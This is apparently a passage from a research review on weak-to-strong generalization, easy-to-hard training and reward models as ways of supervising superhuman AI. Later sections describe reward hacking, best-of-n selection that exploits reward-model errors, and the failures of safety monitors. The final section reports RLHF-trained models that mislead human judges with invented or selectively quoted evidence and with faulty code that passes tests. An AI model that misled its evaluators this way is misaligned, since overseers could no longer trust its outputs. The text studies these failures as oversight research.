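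A possible explanation is that human annotators disagree with one another, while a single AI model applies much the same rule every time. The model's mistakes would then be easier to learn than people's, and weak-to-strong experiments would understate what human labels could achieve. The study did not test this explanation, and it aimed to save annotation work, not to supervise a more capable model.

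### Mistakes that student and supervisor share

A student may also make some of its supervisor's mistakes before training begins. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' errors are after allowing for chance. For yes/no answers, the basic formula is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

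If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they share no more mistakes than expected by chance. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to its answers.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the OpenAI text tasks. Students improved more when their errors differed from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of that correlation reflected the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. Controlling for that difference weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

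Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model got right. Students answered 71.9% of these correctly, which supports the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, students answered 42.2% correctly. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passing from supervisor to student. Some of it may be chance, since a second training run of the ceiling model would probably also get some of those questions right.

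This adds a reason to expect more from human supervisors. A large model may share fewer mistakes with a person than with a small model, so a large student would have more to gain from the person's labels. But Goel and colleagues measured similarity before the student trained on the weak labels. A student could start with few of a person's mistakes and still learn the rest quickly from the labels.

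Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If that trend continues, newer pairs of models could show smaller weak-to-strong gains because they make more of the same mistakes, and that decline would reveal little about people. Researchers could use the same similarity measure to compare small models with people on identical questions, but low similarity would not show whose mistakes are easier to copy.

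### What the theorems require

Several mathematical results describe when weak labels are good enough. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain conditions:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels after training. The misfit, the supervisor's error and the student's error are all averages of squared differences. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, so if the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

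The proof is geometric. The functions the student could learn form a region that contains the truth, and the weak supervisor is a point outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. If the region has no dents, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the squared distance from student to supervisor plus the squared distance from student to truth.

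The theorem applies to numerical predictions scored by squared error. The student must be able to represent the truth and must find the best possible fit to the weak labels. The region must also be convex, meaning that the student can learn any blend of two functions it can learn. This holds when training changes only a network's final linear layer, but generally not when it changes the whole network. A second version of the theorem allows for limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth, but its guarantee is weaker. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. The extension applies either to a convex region or to blends of several strong models, in which case it adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

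None of these conditions concerns the supervisor, so they could hold for a person as well as for a small model. The two supervisors differ in the size of the misfit. If a superhuman model can represent human judgement exactly, including its mistakes, training can bring the misfit to zero, and the theorem then does not guarantee any improvement. In this setting, the human-simulator problem is the case where the supervisor's point lies inside the student's region.

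A large misfit between student and supervisor is a good sign only if the student can represent the truth well. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles and had the model with poorer internal features learn from the better one, the misfit corresponded to a loss of accuracy.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives bounds for classification that imply the supervisor should be well calibrated, so that labels with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. People are often poorly calibrated. For example, participants in Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment were overconfident.

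Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) ask in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* whether a strong student model can reach the truth, rather than only improve on its weak supervisor. They assume that a model's answers come from a mixture of hidden "concepts". For example, a model might answer medical questions sometimes as a doctor would and sometimes as a forum user would. Alignment changes how often the model uses each concept, but not the answers each concept produces. The weak labels show roughly which concept people want, but they are biased, and the strong model isn't given the exact form of the bias.

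Under these assumptions, Somerstep and colleagues prove that two common approaches miss the truth even with unlimited data. One is to train on the weak labels, which pulls the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's bias and its own earlier behaviour. The other is label refinement, in which the strong model reads some weak labels as examples and writes new ones. Suppose people want only the doctor's answers, but after reading the examples the model still assigns a 10% probability to the forum user being the right source. About a tenth of the new labels will then come from the wrong concept, however many it writes. An idealized procedure that works backwards from the biased labels does reach the truth, but Somerstep and colleagues say it may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

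Human supervisors would provide biased labels, and a model is unlikely to know the exact bias in advance. It is less clear that alignment only changes the balance between concepts a model already has, since superhuman work might require concepts it has not yet learned. The proof does not conflict with the misfit theorem, because a student whose error falls from 30% to 5% has improved greatly on its supervisor even if more data would never remove the last 5%.

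All these results are easier to apply when supervisors are familiar with the kind of material they are labelling, but people overseeing superhuman systems often won't be. Jeon and colleagues compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. In their experiments, students often did worse than their supervisors on unfamiliar images, so the researchers developed RAVEN, a method that trains a student on labels from several supervisors. RAVEN starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, then adjusts the weight of each supervisor's labels as the student trains. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no information about the supervisors' accuracy.

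RAVEN needs at least one supervisor that does well on the new material. In the main experiments, the supervisors were versions of the same model trained from different random starting points. People with different backgrounds might vary more, which would make it more likely that at least one does well. But people also share misconceptions, and starting training with the examples on which everyone agrees could teach the model those misconceptions first.

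### Methods that would not transfer to people

Some techniques work partly because the supervisor is a model. *Trust Functions* trains a filter that uses the small model's internal activity to predict which of its weak labels are correct. On a set of knowledge benchmarks, a 1-billion-parameter model supervised one with 13 billion. The larger model scored 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with filtered ones and 81.2% with correct labels. Filtering closed nearly all of the gap between weak and correct labels, but developers cannot read a person's internal activity in this way. The filter also learns from questions with known answers. A leaderboard based on small-model supervisors could therefore rank this method first even though it would be unusable with human supervisors.

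In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) base the decision on the student instead. They train the strong model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. They use its own answer as the label if it probably does, and otherwise use the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter model on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, this method reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for plain finetuning and 62.2% for the confidence loss. The supervisor itself scored 64.9% and the ceiling was 89.9%, so even the best method left most of the gap between them.

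A developer could use the method of Lang and colleagues with human labels, because it doesn't require access to the supervisor's internal workings. The method still needs questions with known answers to teach the model to recognize when it is likely to be right. That skill would have to carry over to questions that no person can answer.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* warns that simply filtering out bad labels can leave a poorer set of questions and weaken the student on hard problems. People would probably have the same problem, because the labels they can vouch for are mostly on questions they find easy.

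### Comparing the two supervisors directly

The evidence does not show whether small models make supervision look easier or harder than it would be with people. Large models may copy people more readily, but people may make more varied mistakes and share fewer of them with the student. A PGR measured with a small model is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit for human supervision. The study by Ye and colleagues gives some reason to trust rankings of methods more than exact scores, but it compared only two methods on one kind of task.

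Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether their results look similar when children of about eight or nine supervise a strong model. A more controlled version would choose a small model that is as accurate as the people on the same questions, then train identical copies of the strong model on each set of labels. Any difference between the trained copies would then come from the pattern of the labels, not their accuracy. The questions should be ones that people get wrong even with plenty of time, and the labels should record how confident each person was and where people disagreed.

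Researchers should repeat the comparison with students of several sizes. If larger students copy fewer mistakes from both small models and people, small models are reasonable stand-ins for people on that task. If larger students copy fewer of the small model's mistakes but more of the people's, the standard experiment will become more misleading as models improve.

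## Familiar questions and tidy datasets

Even if small models made the same mistakes as people, the experiments could still make supervision look too easy. The strong model's pretraining data may have included people's answers to similar questions, so the weak labels would only have to elicit what it had already learned from those answers. The datasets are also tidier than most real work. Every question has a definite answer, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and truth is usually the most noticeable difference between them.

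### Knowledge that people have already written down

Burns and colleagues use the term "pretraining leakage" for cases where a model's pretraining text already contained the knowledge being tested. Their example is SciQ, a set of simple science questions among their 22 text datasets. The GPT-4 models' pretraining text very probably included similar questions that people had answered, for instance on online forums.

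Researchers can rule out memorized answers by writing new questions, but this doesn't remove the leakage. A new question about photosynthesis still concerns facts that people have explained many times.

A superhuman model's best knowledge may be something nobody has written down. Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning on millions of programs and rewards it when its code runs without crashing. The model might learn to recognise a kind of bug that no programmer has named. Nothing in its training text would connect that bug with the word "unsafe", so human reviewers' labels of "safe" and "unsafe" might not elicit this knowledge. Burns and colleagues suspect that such knowledge is harder to elicit than anything in their experiments.

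One of their experiments shows how little elicitation some of these tasks need. On seven text tasks, including SciQ, they compared finetuning with prompts containing five worked examples. Small models did badly with prompts, but the largest did about as well as finetuned models on many of the tasks, even though five examples are too few to teach a model science or ethics. When a weak supervisor provided the labels in the prompt, the largest students matched or beat plain finetuning on weak labels, but finetuning with the confidence loss usually did better still.

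This could mean that large models are easy to elicit in general, which would be good news for supervision, or that these tasks are easy because the models have read so many examples of people doing them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Students that had never seen the answers

Burns and colleagues also tried a task without this kind of leakage. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two versions of DINO, which learns from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted by what each picture shows. The researchers left DINO unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. The table gives the percentage classified correctly in a test on another 10,000 photographs.

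| DINO version | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

Both students outperformed AlexNet, so a student can do better than its supervisor on a task without having seen people perform it. The task also had many possible answers instead of two.

However, people can see and name ImageNet's categories. Photographs of dogs look more like one another than like photographs of lorries, so a model can learn much of the grouping from the pictures alone. Safe programs may not resemble one another in this way. The experiment therefore shows that weak labels can elicit knowledge a model worked out for itself, but it shows this only for knowledge that people also have.

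In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested an ability that people mostly lack. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one by the man. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answer key didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

Wen and colleagues had the model label the examples itself instead of using weak labels. Their method starts with a few random labels and adds or revises one at a time, choosing the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given all the others. It also removes contradictions, such as attributing both post A and post B to the man. The aim is a set of labels that all follow from a single concept the model has already learned. The method reached about 80% accuracy, as high as with correct labels. Prompting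 the model with human labels did significantly worse, but those labels were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than guessing.

This is good evidence that researchers can elicit an ability beyond that of the people involved. But the model had probably read a lot of text by people who mentioned their gender, so the concept was familiar even if the skill was superhuman. Wen and colleagues also tested their method on an unfamiliar preference, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing. No model could have known about that preference without labels, so even a poor human supervisor could have helped.

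How much a student can gain from weak labels depends on how far its pretraining has gone. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of open language models in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Students from early in pretraining failed to outperform their supervisors. The ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly later in pretraining, and it was stronger in models that represented the relevant concepts in a simple, linear form.

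Yao and colleagues also analyse a simplified mathematical model in which the right concept is a direction in space. A student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. If pretraining has turned the student close enough to the right direction, labels from a weak supervisor move it closer until the supervisor's bias stops progress. The proof guarantees this only for students that start within a maximum angle of the right direction, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the function the student has to learn. In simulations, weak labels also helped students that started as far as about 50 degrees away.

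On this account, weak supervision of a superhuman model would work if pretraining had brought the model near the concepts that matter, such as whether a program is safe. Tests on familiar subjects can't show whether it has, because human text has probably already brought the model near the concepts those tests cover.

### What counts as a hard question

Developers might avoid weak labels by training only on questions people can answer correctly, then relying on the model to do well on harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. For example, a safety checker could learn from bugs reviewers understand and then look for bugs they don't.

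Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that this worked surprisingly well. They tested models on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on nothing, and calculated:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

If a model scores 50% on hard questions without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 57% after training on easy ones, the easy questions have provided 70% of the gain from training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues usually found that easy data provided between 70% and 100% of this gain, in some cases with only ten easy examples in the prompt. They conclude that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is.

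Easy questions can be better training data than hard ones, because people label them more accurately. In one experiment on science and mathematics questions, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did, when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

However, "hard" refers to very different levels of difficulty in these studies. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses competition mathematics, and Burns and colleagues use chess puzzles.

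| Questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| School science (Hase and colleagues) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| Science, mathematics and computing (Hase and colleagues) | High school | College |
| Arithmetic word problems (Hase and colleagues) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |
| Competition mathematics (*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*) | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| Chess puzzles (Burns and colleagues) | Rated below a limit between 800 and 1300 | Rated 2000 or above |

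Most of the hard questions are therefore only a few school years beyond the easy ones, and experts can answer them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort could answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also can't rule out that their models had memorized some of the hard answers, so they recommend testing on private questions or ones written after pretraining.

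The results are less encouraging when the difference in difficulty is larger. On college questions, Hase and colleagues' models recovered 74% of the gap after seeing eighth-grade questions, but 57% after third-grade ones. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiment, training on easy puzzles improved average performance, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, which challenge even strong players, the models did no better than without any training, and sometimes slightly worse.

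Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalization because they mostly used human ideas of difficulty. They estimated difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets, using a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

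A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one point higher. Researchers can use the formula behind these probabilities to estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model together.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. As the gap between training and test levels grew, accuracy fell, eventually below that of the same model without the extra training. Difficulty for models was largely unrelated to most measures of difficulty for people, such as school grade.

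So a question that is hard for a person may be easy for a model. Some of the success in earlier studies could come from models generalizing between questions that were about equally easy for them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found that their models were less accurate on the questions people find harder.

The two studies also started from different models. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model that had only been pretrained, so a few examples could elicit a great deal. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, so there was less left to elicit and narrow training could do more damage. On one set of school science questions, their training made almost no difference at any level. Their results are therefore a warning about training on a narrow range of questions, but weaker evidence about how much easy questions can elicit from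 a model that has only been pretrained.

The important questions for supervision are the ones that are hard for experts, whether or not they are hard for the model. None of these experiments tests a model on questions that experts cannot answer.

### Making the datasets less tidy

Even if a model has all the relevant knowledge, an elicitation method could still draw out the wrong thing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) identifies three convenient properties of the usual datasets and introduces new datasets that lack them.

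| Convenient property | Datasets without it |
|---|---|
| No feature is more salient than truth | Mathematics problems where a professor endorses one of two solutions, or where one solution has extra punctuation or a different tense; political statements that differ in both accuracy and political leaning; online comments that may be toxic, sexually explicit or both |
| Right and wrong examples are equally common | Sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% are safe; solutions to mathematics problems, of which anywhere from none to all are correct |
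| Every question has an answer | Mathematics problems mixed with political opinions that are neither true nor false |

In the first row, the distracting features were unrelated to the right answer. The professor, for instance, endorsed a solution chosen at random.

Canavan and colleagues tested methods that use no labels for the task itself. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, then labels again over several rounds, using its own earlier labels as worked examples. Other methods use a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give confident, opposite scores to the same claim followed by "true" and by "false". Principal component analysis (PCA) instead uses the direction in which the difference in internal activity between the two versions varies most.

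They also trained an easy-to-hard probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another. For reference, they included random probes, prompts with random labels, and probes and prompts with correct labels.

Salient distractions caused serious errors. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a professor endorsed one of the solutions. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the distraction was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was accurate, almost every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. Methods that should have found sexually explicit comments mostly found toxic ones instead.

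Unbalanced training data had mixed effects. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every solution in the training data was correct, but did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues had expected both cases to be difficult.

For the computer commands, a method's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The probe had an advantage here because it was trained only on number comparisons, not on the unbalanced data.

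Even these scores may be too high. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have done well partly by recognising the weaker model's style.

A good method would be confident about the mathematics problems and unsure about the political opinions, which have no correct answers. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the variation in a method's scores came from differences among the mathematics problems. The share would be 50% for a method that treated both kinds of question alike and could approach 100% for one that was confident only about mathematics. Every method without access to the correct labels stayed below 60%, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

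The researchers tried two remedies. First, they combined the two approaches by training a probe on the easy labelled questions and the hard unlabelled ones together. Second, they combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that some of them tracked the truth, and used the easy questions to decide how much weight to give each probe.

These remedies helped in some cases. Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that judged the political statements more by accuracy than by leaning. But neither remedy was reliable across all three problems, and Canavan and colleagues warn that developers might not notice such failures. For example, a company might use one of these methods to detect illegal behaviour that people would overlook in an AI system. Without known correct answers to check the method against, the company could discover that it had failed only after serious harm had occurred.

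All these tests are still classification tasks with answer keys, except for the political opinions, where the right response is to be unsure. The study therefore shows that researchers can make the usual kind of test much harder and still score it. It does not test harder knowledge, since the "hard" mathematics is grade-school problems. Some of the mixtures are also artificial. CCS, for example, separated mathematical statements from political ones instead of separating true statements from false ones.

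Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, found a related problem in that setting. Their example is telling cows from camels in pictures where most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A supervisor trained on these pictures may partly learn to recognise the background, and will then mislabel a cow in a desert.

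In their mathematical model, a student given enough labels always outperforms its supervisor if unusual pictures are equally common in both models' training data. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve no matter how many labels it gets, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. A difference of 30 percentage points would therefore reduce the advantage nine times as much as a difference of 10. Experiments with real images supported the theory.

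The standard weak-to-strong experiment avoids this problem by randomly splitting one dataset between supervisor and student. Liu and colleagues found that retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved its performance substantially when the proportions differed widely.

### When almost every case is harmless

Balanced test data can also make a detector look far more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a safety checker is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless programs. On a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of its alarms are real. If it instead checks 100,000 programs, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, it would be expected to flag 95 harmful programs and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

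| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the checker's 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real. Its accuracy on each kind of program hasn't changed, but there are now so many harmless programs that a 5% error rate produces thousands of false alarms.

The checker could still be useful if people can investigate its alarms, because they would examine about 5,000 programs instead of 100,000. But with a superhuman system, they may not be able to tell which alarms are real. They would then have to ignore the alarms or reject about 53 programs for every harmful one they stopped.

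The ranking score that Canavan and colleagues used for computer commands doesn't reveal this problem either. It compares one malicious sequence with one safe sequence, so it stays the same no matter how rare malicious sequences are. Researchers would also need to report how many false alarms a method raises at a realistic rate of harmful cases.

The checker would have to be right on about 99.9% of harmless programs, while still catching 95% of harmful ones, for half its alarms to be real. A balanced test with 1,000 programs of each kind could not confirm this, because a checker that accurate would raise about one false alarm, and a checker with twice the false alarm rate would raise about two. Researchers would need tens of thousands of harmless programs to tell the two checkers apart reliably.

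## From labelling answers to training open-ended output

A safety checker that labels programs correctly is useful by itself, but developers also want to train the systems that write the programs. The third premise of the argument from analogy is that success at labelling carries over to this kind of training.

### Supervision as a yes-or-no question

The best defence of classification tasks comes from Leike, who treats supervision in general as one. However long and complicated a system's output is, a supervisor eventually has to decide whether a statement is true, which of two replies is better, or whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. Each of these questions has only two possible answers. The argument has three steps:

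1. To train or check any behaviour, someone has to judge it.
2. The judgement can take the form of a yes/no label, whatever form the behaviour takes.
3. Developers already know how to turn such labels into behaviour, for instance by training the main model against a reward model.

If all three steps hold, the only thing missing is a correct label, and classification experiments study exactly the missing part.

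The first two steps are hard to dispute. A classification task can be arbitrarily hard. "Is this proof valid?" and "Is this film review positive?" are both yes-or-no questions, but specialists might need months to answer the first. Leike most wants to use these methods on an AI system that does alignment research, where the question would be whether a piece of research is good.

However, reducing the answer to a yes/no label moves all the difficulty to the material the supervisor has to judge. A film review is one paragraph long, while the record of an agent's work may contain thousands of actions. Leike's argument supports using yes/no labels for supervision, but it doesn't show that short, familiar texts are good stand-ins for such records.

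A single label also carries little information about a long piece of work. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and the label records only that someone came to harm, the training algorithm has to determine which actions were responsible. Developers can ask for a label on each step instead, so the problem adds labelling work but doesn't refute the argument.

The third step is the weakest. Experimenters score a classifier on a fixed set of outputs collected before the test. Once developers use the classifier for training, the main model produces new outputs, and training favours the ones that score well. Some of these are good, but others score well because the classifier is wrong about them.

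### Searching for a high score

Suppose a reward model can tell good ordinary replies from bad ones 95% of the time. Most of its errors are mild, but one reply in 200 contains an invented quotation that earns it a higher score than any good reply. If the main model writes a single reply to each request, only 0.5% of its replies will have this flaw.

Now suppose the model writes many candidate replies to each request and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. It will keep a reply with an invented quotation whenever at least one candidate contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ for n independent candidates.

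| Candidates per request | Chance that the chosen reply contains an invented quotation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

With 1,000 candidates, almost every chosen reply is bad, even though the reward model still scores 95% of ordinary replies correctly. Another reward model might have the same accuracy but make all its errors by scoring good replies too low. The chosen reply would then almost always be good, because the model would still score some good candidates correctly.

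Reinforcement learning has a similar effect without listing the candidates. It makes high-scoring replies more likely, so the model might start inventing quotations in most of its replies. The reward model would still score 95% on the original test, because the test contains only the old replies.

Systematic errors that a student copies from its supervisor are particularly worrying in a reward model trained on weak labels. They are the easiest errors to exploit, because the same trick works on many requests. A student with a PGR of 0.8 might have avoided most of its supervisor's random errors but still copied its bias toward confident replies.

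Burns and colleagues hoped that weak-to-strong methods would eventually produce superhuman reward models and safety classifiers, which developers could use to align superhuman models. But they did not train any models against their own reward models. Their list of future work includes checking whether a reward model with a high PGR remains reliable when a model is trained against it with reinforcement learning, and extending the methods to complicated generative tasks.

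The effect was already well known. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences. They then selected or trained replies to score well with a proxy, and checked them with the large model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed this curve:

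gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how much the selected replies differ from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. For large n, d² is approximately log n − 1, so d grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. If α were 1 and β were 0.3, the gain would peak at about 43 candidates and be about a fifth lower at 1,000.

Bigger proxies and more preference data reduced the problem. A larger main model didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one did. This is mildly reassuring about stronger systems, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

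Their design also shows that researchers can study open-ended output without human experts by treating a large reward model's preferences as correct. A weak-to-strong experiment could do the same. Researchers would train a small reward model on the large one's preferences, train a strong student on the small model's labels, and then train a chatbot against the student. The large reward model has its own quirks, so a good result would show only that the chatbot's output scores well with that model. Still, the experiment would include the final step, which Burns and colleagues left out.

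### Whether accuracy predicts good training

Researchers normally compare reward models by accuracy, much as they compare models in weak-to-strong experiments. RewardBench, a widely used test, measures how often a reward model picks the better of two replies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to yield worse chatbots when used for training.

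That result might reflect an overused test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder one with 1,865 mostly new requests. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Scores on the two tests also agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained, perhaps because other developers had tuned theirs to the older test.

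One part of the new test covers questions with many equally good answers, which are common in open-ended work. For example, a model asked to name a colour of the rainbow could give any of seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer, without strongly preferring, say, red over green. A pairwise test with one right answer can't detect such arbitrary preferences, but training would amplify them and narrow the chatbot's range of answers.

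Malik and colleagues then checked whether scores on their test predicted the quality of replies chosen through best-of-16 sampling. Across 113 reward models, the correlation was 0.87. This is strong evidence that accuracy matters when a reward model only has to choose among a few candidates. But 16 candidates is a mild search, and six of the seven task sets used to measure quality have answers a computer can check, so the result mostly links one score based on known answers to others of the same kind.

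Results differed with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot with each of 17 reward models. Those with very low test scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well, as long as they suited the chatbot. Reward models built from a different line of models, or trained on different kinds of requests, did much worse. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the chatbot.

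These results make small improvements in accuracy hard to interpret. In the replication by Le and colleagues, the most that a student outperformed its weak supervisor on a helpfulness dataset was about three points. If a gap of almost 19 points can have no visible effect after training, a gain of three may not have one either. The two studies used different tests, so this is only a rough comparison. A developer could avoid one of the mismatches by building the strong student from the same model as the chatbot.

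The training results may also understate over-optimization. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best version of the chatbot from any point in training, across several settings, so a chatbot that improved and then got worse would be reported at its peak. Finding that peak requires a reliable way to score the chatbot, which a supervisor of a superhuman system would lack.

### How far apart the scores are

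Accuracy depends only on which reply gets the higher score, but training also depends on how much higher it is. Suppose reply A is better than B, and B is better than C. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. It ranks every pair correctly but pushes the main model only weakly towards A. Another scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. It gets one of the three pairs wrong but pushes the main model strongly towards A.

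Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores vary across the replies the main model is likely to write. They prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. In their bound, the minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum time.

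They tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using another reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the main model's own replies and replies from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the reward models, with all scores converted to the same scale.

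| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the main model's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the main model's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the main model significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than the perfectly accurate one. But with longer training against an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

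The squeezed reward model is artificial, and a developer who noticed the problem could spread its scores out. The two accuracy columns are more worrying for weak-to-strong experiments. Among the three reward models trained on preference data, the one trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the replies it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained other models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns high scores without doing what people want. A weak-to-strong experiment that tests the student on held-out examples from its own dataset measures the first kind of accuracy, which is less useful than the second.

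Razin and colleagues also show that the best reward model for training one model may not be the best for training another, because different models write different replies. PGR is calculated for a classifier and a dataset, without accounting for the model that the classifier will train. No score that leaves out that model can fully predict the outcome of training.

Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, which depends only on how the model ranks the candidates. The example with 1,000 candidates doesn't contradict this, since its reward model was wrong 5% of the time. More accurate reward models are also usually harder to exploit. Low accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, though high accuracy isn't enough to show that one is safe to train against.

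### Training that misleads the supervisor

People can be as vulnerable to this as reward models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Some answers were about long stories from QuALITY, the reading test used in debate experiments, and others were computer programs. The researchers knew which answers were correct, so they could compare the judges' accuracy before and after the model went through ordinary RLHF.

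Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the stories and 18.3 points on the programs. On the stories, the trained model sometimes invented or selectively quoted evidence for a wrong answer. On the programming tasks, it learned to write faulty programs that still passed the tests people ran.

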